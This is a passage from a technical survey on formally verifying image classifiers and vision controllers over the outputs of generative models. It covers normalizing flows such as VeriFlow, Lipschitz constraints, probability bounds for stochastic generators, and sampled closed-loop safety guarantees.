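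Limiting the Lipschitz constant carries a similar risk. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) retrains a decoder that reconstructs images sent over a noisy radio channel. Retraining lowered the decoder's constant from 215.6 to 25.5 and the guaranteed limit on average pixel error from above 1 to 0.08, with little loss of image quality. Lowering the constant could harm a generator more, because its latent variables are supposed to change the image, while channel noise is not.

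Pruning, which removes connections from a trained network, is useful mainly for finding counterexamples. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) searches a pruned classifier for inputs that may also fool the original. A proof about the pruned network would not apply to the original, because the two networks compute different functions.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent vector. Its decoder draws one 96 × 96 image for each physical state, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole balanced on it. On four control problems, the decoder matched the camera images better than a conditional GAN did, and the verifier's bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. For the cart and pole, removing the latent vector accounted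 for nearly all the improvement.

As with mode collapse, the bounds are narrower partly because the proof covers less, leaving out any change in lighting or background. This omission matters little for a simple simulated cart, but more for a car approaching an obstacle on a real road.

The controller under test also helps to train this decoder, which raises a milder version of the objection to Hanspal and Lomuscio's method. The training loss gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller, and penalizes generated images that make the controller act differently than it does on the real ones. If this penalty has too much weight, the decoder fits the controller instead of the camera. For the cart and pole, raising the weight from 0.1 to 100 multiplied the image error by more than eight, while the simulated motion stayed close to the real motion. Geng and colleagues therefore use the lower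 weight.

Akinwande and colleagues restore variation in appearance with a few latent variables that represent physical conditions such as lighting. The vehicle's state passes through a linear layer and a series of convolutional layers, which determine the scene's geometry. The latent variables enter only near the end, where they rescale and shift whole channels of the image. The design also avoids layers that divide by a quantity computed from the input, because verifiers bound such divisions loosely.

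The resulting generators were smaller and more accurate than the GANs. For the colour version of the emergency-braking problem, a generator with 29,000 parameters had a structural similarity of 0.823 to held-out images, where 1 is a perfect match. The GAN scored 0.489 with 3.86 million parameters. A more realistic generator therefore doesn't have to be larger, at least when a simulator supplies the exact state and lighting for every training image, labels that celebrity photographs lack.

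The same study also improved the verifier. For the greyscale GAN at 20 decisions per second, Cai and colleagues left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled all of these without changing the generator. In total, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs came from working backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it. The full analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

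In the colour version, the query with the original GAN did not fit in the memory of an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Within 550 hours, the verifier proved 4,677 cells safe with the small generator and found failures in 3,498. It had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the other 1,825 cells.

For that result, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that estimates distance from the image, because the original used attention. Given ten hours for each estimator, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional one of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention-based one of similar size, and 10 with an attention-based one as large as the original. The largest estimator was the most accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for each of the other two.

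## Does an invertible generator make the proof easier?

Invertibility makes it easier to tell which images a proof covers, but it does not tighten the verifier's bounds. A normalizing flow can compute the exact latent vector of any photograph, so a latent region around that vector covers the photograph itself, whereas a VAE's region covers only a reconstruction. Checking whether a proof over a latent region Z covers another image requires only computing that image's latent vector and testing whether it lies in Z. With a GAN, the same check requires a search through Z.

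The flow's exact densities come from the change-of-variables formula. Let F be the flow, from latent vector to image, and let p_B be the density of the base distribution, from which the flow draws its latent vectors. The density of an image x is then

p_D(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F⁻¹ at x. The determinant measures how much F⁻¹ expands or shrinks volume near x. For example, F(z) = 2z spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves.

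### Additive and affine coupling

Most flows for images consist of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It leaves x₁ unchanged and uses it to decide how to change x₂. In additive coupling,

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁),

where m is an ordinary neural network. The layer is invertible whatever m computes, because x₁ is still there to undo the change: x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁). If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise affine. Its matrix of partial derivatives has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is always 1.

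Affine coupling, which the well-known flows RealNVP and Glow use, also rescales x₂:

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t are neural networks and the multiplication is entry by entry. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the entries of s(x₁) over all layers, as *Learning stochastic multiscale models through normalizing flows* (2026) sets out, so it varies from image to image.

A solver for linear constraints and ReLUs cannot represent an affine coupling layer exactly. Even if a piecewise-affine function replaced the layer's exponential, the layer would still multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. A verifier can relax this product, as GenBaB does, or a general nonlinear optimiser can handle it directly. *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (2026) takes the second approach, turning each operation of a trained affine coupling flow into a constraint of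 an optimisation problem.

Since every coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, a flow has to mix the entries between layers. The simplest way is to reorder them. A more flexible way is an LU-factorised layer, which computes LUx + b, where L is a lower triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal and U is an upper triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Triangular matrices are easy to invert, and the determinant is the product of U's diagonal entries, which is the same for every input. The number of weights grows with the square of the dimension, from about 615,000 for a 28 × 28 digit to 151 million for a 64 × 64 colour picture.

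### Bounds on the forward pass

A verifier runs the flow forwards, from latent vector to image, and has the same difficulties as with any other network. For example, an additive coupling layer with two inputs can use m(x₁) = |x₁|, which two ReLUs can compute. This layer bends the straight segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) into a V with ends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and its point at (0, 0). Any convex set that contains the V also contains (0, 1), which no point on the segment maps to. The limit that Mao and colleagues proved for layer-by-layer relaxations therefore applies to invertible generators too.

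Bounds can also loosen faster through affine coupling layers than through additive ones. Suppose that x₂ and m(x₁) both lie between 0 and 1, and that one layer adds m(x₁) to x₂ and a later layer subtracts it again. The result is x₂, but interval arithmetic bounds it between −1 and 2, which is three times as wide as the true range. Now suppose that x₂ and s(x₁) both lie between −1 and 1, and that one layer multiplies x₂ by exp(s(x₁)) and a later layer divides by it. The result is again x₂, but the interval bounds are about ±7.4. Each repeat of the additive pair widens the range by 2, while each repeat of the affine pair multiplies its width by about 7.4. Linear bounds lose less than intervals, but for affine coupling they must also relax the exponential and the product.

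Invertibility can help with the bounds themselves in one way. A continuous map with a continuous inverse sends the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren et al., 2023) uses this property to verify invertible networks by bounding only the outputs from the boundary of the input region. If these outputs all lie in a safe set without holes, the outputs from the interior do too.

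On a network with two inputs and two outputs, bounding only the region's boundary required splitting it into 20 pieces, while the usual method of bounding the whole region required 64. Total time fell from 306 to 86 seconds. With three inputs, the reduction was about 35%. On a network with 12 inputs, bounding the boundary proved a property that bounding the whole region could not prove without splitting, but it took more than two hours.

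Checking only the boundary is unlikely to help with images. A box in 784 dimensions has 1,568 faces, each with 783 dimensions, so the verifier would have to solve 1,568 problems almost as large as the original. The classifier is also not invertible, since it turns 784 pixels into ten scores. Only the flow is invertible, and the set of images that the classifier labels correctly may have holes, so checking the boundary could miss mislabelled images inside it.

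Liang and colleagues extend the method to networks whose layers never get wider, if the weight matrices have full rank and the activations are strictly increasing. This excludes ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs. On random networks with 50 to 80 inputs, the extension narrowed DeepZ's output ranges by 2% to 24%.

### Density level sets as latent balls

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) designed the flow in *VeriFlow* for verification. It consists of additive coupling layers and invertible affine layers, so it is piecewise affine and its Jacobian determinant is constant. They want to verify a classifier over a density level set, meaning all images whose density exceeds a threshold t. The constant determinant makes that set easy to describe in latent space.

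If |det J(x)| is a constant c for every image, the change-of-variables formula becomes p_D(x) = c · p_B(F⁻¹(x)). An image then has density above t exactly when its latent vector has base density above t/c. So F maps each level set of the base distribution onto a level set of the image distribution with the same probability.

Abu Zaid and colleagues choose the base distribution so that its level sets have flat sides. For d independent Laplace variables of unit scale,

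p_B(z) = 2⁻ᵈ · exp(−‖z‖₁), where ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |z_d|.

The density depends only on the L1 norm ‖z‖₁ and falls as the norm grows, so each level set is an L1 ball, all z with ‖z‖₁ < r. The usual Gaussian base would give round balls, which need quadratic constraints. An L1 ball has 2ᵈ flat faces, but one extra variable uᵢ per dimension and 2d + 1 linear constraints are enough to describe it (201 constraints in 100 dimensions). The constraints are uᵢ ≥ zᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −zᵢ for each i, and u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r.

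The radius depends on how much probability the set must contain. The absolute value of a unit Laplace variable has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the sum of 100 independent such values has a Gamma(100, 1) distribution, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. This sum is below about 78 in 1% of draws, so the 1% level set is the image of the L1 ball of radius 78.

Many verifiers accept only a range for each input. A box is a poor substitute for this ball, whether it is large enough to contain the ball or small enough to fit inside it:

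| Latent region | Range of z₁ + … + z₁₀₀ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball of radius 78 | −78 to 78 | 1% |
| Smallest box around the ball | −7,800 to 7,800 | All but about 10⁻³² |
| Largest cube inside the ball | −78 to 78 | About 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The outer box allows every latent variable to reach 78 at once, while the ball allows one to reach 78 only if the other 99 are zero. A proof over the outer box would be valid for the level set and cover practically everything the flow can generate, but it would also have to cover corners that random sampling would never reach, and it would rarely succeed. The inner box is easier to verify but covers almost none of what the flow can generate.

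Zonotopes do not solve the problem either, because the L1 ball in three dimensions is an octahedron, and no zonotope has triangular faces. A base density that depends only on the largest |zᵢ| would instead make every level set a box. Abu Zaid and colleagues show this version on a 2026 poster, but in the 2024 preprint of *VeriFlow* they had decided against it because early experiments suggested that the flow would fit the data less well.

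### What the experiments verified

For the preprint, Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 10 × 10 pixels and trained one flow for each digit, with three additive coupling layers of 100 neurons. They first used Marabou to look for counterexamples to the property that a classifier is confident whenever it labels an image as a 7, and likewise for 8. The counterexamples looked like noise when the input could be any 10 × 10 image, but like digits when it had to lie in the 1% level set.

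They also searched less typical images, those in the outermost 10% of the distribution but not the outermost 1%. For a unit Laplace base, this region lies outside the ball of radius 113 and inside the ball of radius 125. Marabou found odd-looking digits there that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

The proofs used the flow trained on zeros and classifiers with 1 to 15 layers. Each proof had to show that the classifier labels every generated image as a zero. Marabou and ERAN (run with zonotopes) both finished within seconds on a laptop. Their run times grew roughly in proportion to the classifier's depth, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN.

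The size of the latent region mattered much more. With the one-layer classifier and a larger region, Marabou reached its 200-second time limit on a region that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds. Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou's preliminary bounds determine whether most ReLUs are active or inactive when the region is small, but do so for few when it is large. ERAN's single zonotope pass takes about the same time either way, but its bounds get looser as the region grows, and it cannot produce a counterexample if the proof fails.

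All of these proofs covered only part of the 1% level set, because ERAN needed a zonotope as its input. Even a proof over the whole set would leave out 99% of the flow's probability. With the unit Laplace base, a random latent vector has a norm of about 100, give or take 10, so nearly all generated images come from outside the 1% set, a ball of radius 78. The ball that holds 99% has a radius of about 125, only 1.6 times as large, but in 100 dimensions it has about 10²⁰ times the volume.

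The 2026 version switches to the original 28 × 28 digits, with a one-block flow for zeros and a two-layer classifier. The property to prove is a form of robustness in which every image in the level set gets the same label as all images within a distance ε of it. Encoding the nearby image adds 784 inputs to the 784 latent variables. Marabou proved the property for ε = 0.001 in 3.7 seconds. Checking images one at a time took longer than that beyond about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with α,β-CROWN. Since the usual test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, one proof over the level set could save time.

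But Marabou behaved erratically on queries with several networks, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the level set with a small box near its centre that contains less than 1% of the set. They acknowledge that verifying the full property may take longer than 3.7 seconds. Neither version reports a proof over a complete level set, even for images of 100 pixels.

### Do the level sets contain the right images?

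A level set describes the flow's distribution, which may differ from that of real images. Because the flow is invertible, we can check for a difference by computing the latent vectors of held-out images and comparing them with the base distribution. For images of zeros, the norms matched well. The share of images within any given radius differed from the intended share by at most 3.75 percentage points. The directions did not match. Only about half of the 784 latent variables passed a test of whether positive and negative values were equally common, and the latent vectors failed a further test of their directions.

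Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the level sets contain about the right share of real digits but probably also contain images unlike any real digit. A property proved for the whole set still holds for the real digits in it, but the other images may prevent a proof. If the norms differ moderately from the intended distribution, the designer can adjust the radius until the ball contains a share q of held-out images.

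The unrealistic images probably come from the tips of the ball, where one latent variable is 78 and the rest are zero. In a random draw from the Laplace base, the largest of the 100 absolute values is usually about 5, so training does not cover such points. Solvers tend to return extreme points as counterexamples, as Abu Zaid and colleagues found in their first experiments.

They therefore replaced the Laplace base with one whose L1 norm has a log-normal distribution. The 1% ball then reaches about 6 times as far as the largest entry of a typical draw, down from 15 times. This base has lower density very close to the origin, so each level set has a tiny hole in the middle, but including the hole in the region does not make a proof unsound.

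The constant determinant limits how well the flow can fit the data. With one latent variable, F must be a straight line, so a Laplace base can produce only a shifted and stretched Laplace distribution. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that the restriction remains in higher dimensions. For some distributions, the flow cannot get closer than a fixed distance however large the network is, and the learned density has exactly as many peaks as the base density. Affine coupling layers do not have this limit.

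For a distribution with two separate clusters, their constant-determinant flow gave both clusters the wrong density and left a thin bridge of high density between them. In verification, such a bridge would put blends of two kinds of image into the level set. The flow maps an L1 ball to the level set, and because the ball is connected and the flow is continuous, the level set must be connected too. If a flow is trained on both zeros and ones, any level set that contains typical examples of both must therefore also contain a path of images between them. Training a separate flow for each digit avoids the most serious cases of this problem.

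Draxler and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to learn the distribution of the latent norm, which the 2026 version of VeriFlow does. The other is to use a base distribution with several peaks, but then a level set would no longer be a single ball, and the verifier might need a separate query for each part.

VeriFlow fits digits, clothing and small colour photographs better than MACow, which Abu Zaid and colleagues consider the strongest earlier flow with a constant determinant. They do not compare VeriFlow with Glow or RealNVP. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) notes that flows like RealNVP have largely replaced those with constant determinants in anomaly detection, but lists verification among the fields where a constant determinant is still an advantage.

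### Is probabilistic control unique to flows?

The designer of a GAN knows the distribution of its latent vectors, so any latent region has a known probability. The same holds for a VAE's decoder when its latent vectors come from the prior distribution. The taxiing proof of Katz and colleagues, for example, covers at least 64% of the images that its GAN would draw at random for a given aircraft position. Abu Zaid and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they argue that GANs and VAEs can restrict a proof to realistic images but give no control over how probable those images are.

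A GAN or VAE does not give an exact density for a given image. Its designer can choose a region that holds 64% of the probability but cannot tell whether it contains the most typical 64% of images. A GAN may also map a latent vector from the edge of the latent distribution to an ordinary image. With VeriFlow, a latent vector with a smaller norm always maps to an image with a higher density. A flow with affine coupling lies in between, since it gives the density of every image but its level sets have no simple shape in latent space.

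A high-density image is also not necessarily typical. Under the Laplace base, F(0) is the image with the highest density, but random draws almost never land near it. The ranking of images by density also depends on how the image file encodes brightness. Squaring each pixel value multiplies the density by a factor that differs between images, according to the change-of-variables formula, so two images can swap ranks even though each looks the same as before on a suitably adjusted screen. Their latent vectors and the probability of any fixed set of images stay the same.

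A flow's ability to compute a density exactly also doesn't make that density robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) demonstrates successful attacks on the densities of Glow and RealNVP. An attacker might therefore be able to use small pixel changes to manipulate a system that accepts only images inside a verified level set.

### One latent variable for every pixel value

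The main drawback of a flow is its long latent vector. A continuous map with a continuous inverse cannot change the number of dimensions, so a flow needs as many latent variables as the image has values. The taxiing generator has two latent variables, but a flow for the same images would need 128. Splitting the range of each one once would give 2¹²⁸ cells, even before the verifier divided up the aircraft's position and heading.

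Bound propagation does not need to split inputs, which is why ERAN could handle 100 latent variables in milliseconds. But when the bounds are too loose, there is no good alternative. The verifier can split unstable neurons instead of inputs, but a region that holds a useful share of the probability will probably leave many neurons unstable in both the flow and the classifier. A flow therefore lacks the computational advantage of a short latent vector.

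A designer can make the query small again by restricting it to a line or a plane in the latent space. The line-following method of Mirman and colleagues should work on a piecewise-affine flow as it does on a ReLU decoder, and because the flow's encoding is exact, the original photographs lie on the line. But as with a decoder, a proof along a line covers a set of probability zero under the generator's distribution.

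Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use this approach with Glow, which encodes each 64 × 64 pixel image of a face as 12,288 latent variables. They want to guarantee that a classifier gives the same answer for people who differ only in an attribute such as skin tone. They find the direction of an attribute by subtracting the average latent vector of photographs without it from the average of those with it. The region to verify is a line segment in that direction, centred on the original photograph's latent vector.

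LASSI also uses invertibility to remove the generator, Glow, from the proof. Its classifier first runs Glow backwards to get the latent vector and then classifies that vector. For every image F(z) that Glow can generate, running Glow backwards returns exactly z, so the two steps cancel and the proof only has to cover the smaller network that classifies z. Hanspal and Lomuscio's encoding head also leaves out the decoder, but it inverts only the small layer that they attach to the classifier's features. LASSI requires a classifier that takes its input from Glow, so it does not help verify an existing image classifier.

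In a test on 312 photographs, the classifier had to detect smiles regardless of how pale the skin was. Peychev and colleagues certified 98.0% of the photographs for their classifier, 0.6% for one with ordinary training, and 12.2% for one that also trained on generated variants. All three classifiers were about 86% accurate. When three attributes could vary together, they certified 86.5% of the photographs for their classifier. Each photograph took up to six seconds, and the method also worked at 128 × 128 pixels, with 49,152 latent variables.

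These certificates hold only with high probability, because LASSI classifies many noisy copies of its input instead of computing bounds. Much of the improvement comes from training the network to ignore the chosen attributes. The segment may also leave out faces that a person would consider equivalent.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) relies on the exact density instead. It uses flows to encode data about people so that nobody can reliably infer a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the encoding. Given the density of each group's original data, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of that group's encodings. Comparing these densities between groups gives an upper bound on how accurately any adversary could infer the attribute. This requires no bounds on a classifier, but the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the original density, which is hard to obtain for images.

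## What happens to the guarantee when the generator draws random numbers?

In a GAN, a flow or a VAE decoder, the latent vector completely determines the image, and the proofs described so far rely on this. Other generators draw random numbers partway through the computation. An autoencoder that encodes a photograph and then samples a latent vector near the encoding can return a different image each time. A stochastic diffusion sampler adds fresh noise after most of its denoising steps.

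A verifier can still treat such a generator as an ordinary function if each draw becomes an extra input. Suppose the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the photograph x. The latent vector is then μ(x) + σ(x)η, where η is standard normal noise, so the decoded image depends only on x and η. Let F(x, η) be the classifier's output on that image and Y the set of permitted outputs. There are three kinds of guarantee:

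- Worst case: F(x, η) is in Y for every η in a bounded set B.
- Probability bound: a proof shows that F(x, η) falls outside Y with probability at most ε.
- Estimate: random samples give a value for ε, with confidence 1 − δ that the true probability is no higher.

The number ε is an upper bound on how often the generator's random draws make the system fail, while δ is the chance that the verifier drew misleading samples and reported a false bound. A worst-case proof involves neither number, but it does not cover draws outside B.

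The meaning of ε also depends on what the generator is for. If the deployed system passes each camera image through an autoencoder before classifying it, ε limits the failure rate that users would see. If the generator only stands in for the camera, as in the taxiing example, ε limits the failure rate over generated images. The rate on a particular runway could be different, for example if skid marks are common there but rare in the generated images.

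### The cost of cutting off Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a worst-case proof over all possible draws is usually hopeless. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model can output garbage when a latent variable takes an extreme value, however unlikely that value is. The verifier therefore has to restrict the noise to a bounded range.

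A standard normal variable lies between −2 and 2 with probability 95.4%. For d independent variables, the probability that all of them do is 0.954 to the power d, which shrinks quickly:

| Noise variables | Probability inside [−2, 2]ᵈ | Half-width of a box that holds 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.0 |
| 32 | 23% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 153,600 | About 10⁻³¹⁰⁶ | 5.4 |

The last row is for a diffusion sampler that draws noise 50 times to generate a 32 × 32 colour image. Each draw has 3,072 entries, as many as the image, so there are 50 × 3,072 noise inputs. In general, T sampling steps on d-dimensional data give T × d noise inputs. Some samplers can switch off the noise between steps, which leaves only the 3,072 entries of the starting noise.

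The half-widths in the last column grow slowly, but they understate how much harder the proof becomes. In 100 dimensions, a typical draw is about 10 from the centre, while the corners of the 99% box are about 39 away. A worst-case proof has to cover these corners, where every variable is extreme at once.

Suppose that a score is m + (z₁ + … + z₁₀₀)/10, where the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables, and that the system fails when the score is negative. Over the 99% box, the sum divided by 10 can be as low as −38.9, so a worst-case proof needs m to be at least 38.9. However, the sum divided by 10 is itself a standard normal variable, which falls below −2.33 only 1% of the time, so m = 2.33 keeps the failure rate at 1%. The worst-case proof needs a margin almost 17 times as large because it must cover the case where all 100 variables are at their lowest values in the box, however unlikely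 that is.

A designer can avoid the cut-off by training the generator with uniform latent variables, as Katz and colleagues did, because the box then contains every possible draw. But a proof still has to cover the corners of the box.

### Proving a bound on the probability of failure

Dvijotham and colleagues give an early method for bounding the failure probability directly. Their decoder takes an ordinary input x, which may lie anywhere in a set X, and a Gaussian latent vector z. The property fails when a linear function of the output, v(x, z), is zero or more. The method has four steps:

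1. Choose a box for z, and compute a range for every neuron over that box and X.
2. Use these ranges to find a linear function g + ν·z that is at least v(x, z) for every x in X and every z in the box.
3. Compute the probability that this linear function is zero or more. Since ν·z is normal with standard deviation ‖ν‖, the probability is Φ(g/‖ν‖), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
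4. Add the probability that z falls outside the box.

The result is

P(failure) ≤ Φ(g/‖ν‖) + P(z outside the box).

If g = −3‖ν‖, the first term is 0.13%. But with four latent variables and a box from −2 to 2, the second term is 17%, so the method cannot prove a failure rate below 17%. A wider box reduces the second term but loosens the linear bound. The method therefore uses gradient descent to adjust the box and the linear function together.

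The bound is slightly stronger than the definition requires. The linear function lies above v for all x in X at once, so the bound also limits the probability of drawing a z that fails for at least one x in X.

Dvijotham and colleagues ran a small experiment that involved no images. They trained a model to complete rising curves from a few known points, using a decoder with three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each. For inputs in short intervals, they computed upper and lower limits on the prediction that hold with probability at least 99%. The limits rose along the curve, as expected. They left conditional VAEs and GANs for future work.

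Another approach is to divide the latent space into boxes and add up their probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a box that holds more than 99.999% of the Gaussian probability. It uses CROWN to classify each smaller box as safe, unsafe or unknown, and then splits the most probable unknown box. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the chance that the system is safe, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The region outside the starting box counts as neither safe nor unsafe, so it widens the gap between the bounds but keeps them valid. As with any method that splits inputs, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the latent dimension.

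*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits unstable neurons instead. Its comparison includes the taxiing generator and controller, with Gaussian noise on the four inputs. For each query, a method had 120 seconds to determine whether the property holds with probability at least 95%. An earlier method that splits inputs decided every query, in 0.08 seconds on average. The better of the paper's two neuron-splitting methods decided 95% of them and took 21 seconds. But on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 256 units, input splitting decided 23% of queries and neuron splitting decided all of them. A short latent vector therefore reduces the computation needed for probability bounds as well as for worst-case proofs.

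BaB-prob gives a proof in theory, but in their experiments Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case by sampling, because computing it exactly takes too long in many dimensions. Their answers are therefore statistical, with confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

### Noise inside the network

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) extends probability bounds to networks whose layers are themselves random. The method passes information about averages, as well as ranges, from layer to layer.

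Berrada and colleagues' toy example shows the benefit, although it contains a mistake. In effect, a layer draws X from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to the range 0 to 1, and the task is to find an upper bound on the average of e⁻ˣ. The worst case is X = 0, which gives a bound of 1. On this range, e⁻ˣ is never above the straight line 1 − 0.632x, so its average is at most 1 − 0.632 times the average of X. Berrada and colleagues take the average of X to be 1 and get 0.37. But truncation lowers that average to 0.54, so the correct bound is 0.66. The exact average of e⁻ˣ is 0.61, so 0.37 is not a valid upper bound. The corrected bound is still much tighter than the worst-case bound.

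The method needs each layer's output to stay within a bounded range, so for Gaussian noise the verifier must again cut off the tails and account for their probability.

*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studies an autoencoder that encodes an image, samples a latent vector and decodes that vector. An attacker may change every pixel of the image by a small amount, which changes the mean and spread of the latent distribution that the encoder outputs. The verifier therefore has to cover every latent distribution that such an attack can produce.

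They find a single latent region S, called a support set, that has probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the set, where δ is a failure rate, like ε above. If the decoder's error is at most t for every z in S, then for any permitted change to the image, the error is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ. The second half of the proof is therefore an ordinary worst-case query about the decoder over S.

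To build S, the method bounds the encoder's means and spreads by interval arithmetic, then extends the range of means on both sides until each of the d latent variables falls inside its range with probability at least (1 − δ)^(1/d). With δ = 0.05 and 32 latent variables, that is 99.84% per variable. Even if the attacker could not change the encoding at all, S would have to extend about 3.2 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

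The 95% guarantee applies to each altered image separately. It covers an attacker who chooses the image before the autoencoder draws its noise, but not one who can see the noise first.

Xu and colleagues use these bounds to train the encoder and decoder to keep the guaranteed error small. Their method, CIVET, averages the bound over three support sets of different sizes. The table shows the limit on mean squared error, guaranteed with 95% probability, after three kinds of training. Adversarial training uses attacked images but no bounds.

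| Images | Largest pixel change | Standard | Adversarial | CIVET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 0.1426 | 0.0648 | 0.0089 |
| Digits | 0.3 | 0.1884 | 0.0972 | 0.0274 |
| Colour photographs | 2/255 | 0.0340 | 0.0167 | 0.0055 |
| Colour photographs | 8/255 | 0.2098 | 0.0760 | 0.0153 |

Training with CIVET somewhat increases the error on unaltered images. In the last row, the error rose from 0.0041 with standard training to 0.0062 with CIVET. Training also took 296 minutes instead of 45, though using a single support set reduced this to 86 minutes.

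CIVET makes the autoencoder more robust and also tightens the bounds. For digits with changes of up to 0.1, the strongest attack on the standard model caused an error of 0.0873, well below the guaranteed limit of 0.1426. For the CIVET model, the error was 0.0078, close to the limit of 0.0089. The method passes boxes through both networks, which would usually give bounds that are far too loose, but training can apparently adapt a network to a crude verifier.

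These guarantees cover how well the autoencoder reproduces an image, not how a classifier labels it. The theorem accepts any error measure, so the error could be set to 1 when a classifier mislabels the decoded image and 0 otherwise, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. The verifier would then have to analyze the encoder, decoder and classifier together, whereas a proof around a fixed photograph excludes the encoder.

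### Every appearance, but only sampled starting states

A closed-loop proof has to account for variation in where the vehicle starts and in what its surroundings look like. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample starting states, because driving records can show how often each state occurs. They take the worst case over the latent variables that represent lighting, road texture and other surroundings, because nobody knows how these are distributed.

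For each sampled state, α,β-CROWN bounds the controller's output over all latent vectors, and the equations of motion turn these bounds into a set of possible next states. The method repeats this for K steps. The latent vector may change at every step, so the proof covers a car that drives from sun into shade. A sampled state counts as safe only if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

If the verifier proves |V| of N sampled states safe, then with confidence 1 − δ,

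P(a random starting state is safe for K steps) ≥ |V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

For example, suppose the verifier proves all 1,000 sampled states safe and we want 99% confidence. The square root is √(ln 200/2000), or about 0.051, so the bound is about 0.948. States that the verifier leaves undecided are not counted as safe, so looseness in the verifier's own bounds lowers the result but does not make it false.

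The formula is conservative when every sample succeeds. If fewer than 99.5% of starting states were provably safe, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be below 1%. The same 1,000 proofs therefore support a lower bound of 0.995 with 99% confidence.

Sampling avoids the growth in the number of cells as the dimension increases. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, a drone's state has seven numbers, and dividing the range of each into 100 slices would give 10¹⁴ cells. They instead sampled 2,000 states for every system, whatever its dimension. But the resulting guarantee allows some starting states to be unsafe and does not identify them. At the 95% confidence they chose, their formula cannot guarantee a safety probability above 0.969, even if all 2,000 proofs succeed.

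#### The assumption about the generator

The theorem is about real images, so it needs an assumption that links them to generated ones. Let h(s, ω) be the real image at state s in surroundings ω, and g(s, z) the generated one. Ma and colleagues assume that for every s and ω there is some latent vector z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is now a distance between images. The verifier must then cover every image within ε of a generated one, as Katz and colleagues had suggested.

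To test the assumption, Ma and colleagues took held-out images and searched for the latent vector that best reproduced each one. The average error fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. They note that this method may overstate the error, because the search can miss a better latent vector. But the assumption is about the worst image in any state and any surroundings, so an average over test images can't establish it. The stated confidence of 95% covers only the sampling of starting states, not the risk that this assumption is false.

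#### Results

Ma and colleagues tested a taxiing aircraft, a simulated car, a one-tenth-scale car on a physical track and a simulated drone. The generators have ten latent variables, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the distribution has no tails to truncate. For the aircraft and the two cars, the generator is a fully connected network that outputs 8 × 16 greyscale images. In an earlier preprint of the same work, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed Katz and colleagues in training a small network to imitate a convolutional GAN. The drone's generator is convolutional and produces 64 × 64 images.

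They also train the controller to be verifiable. The training loss penalizes fast growth of the set of reachable states, which the verifier bounds, and the number of steps K increases during training. They report that these controllers had considerably higher safety bounds than controllers from three earlier methods and drove about as well or better. One of the earlier methods could not train a drone controller because it requires verification over every possible input image.

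In one comparison, a diffusion-style generator that removes the predicted noise in a single step replaced the aircraft's GAN. A small network expands a short latent vector into the noisy starting image. The controller trained with the GAN earned higher rewards and had better safety bounds. The comparison covers only one small diffusion generator and does not test repeated denoising.

### Sampling inside the verifier

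The verifier can also use random numbers, even if the generator doesn't. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which uses samples to tighten linear bounds. It runs the network on random points from the region and uses the smallest and largest values observed for each neuron's input, instead of computing a guaranteed range as usual.

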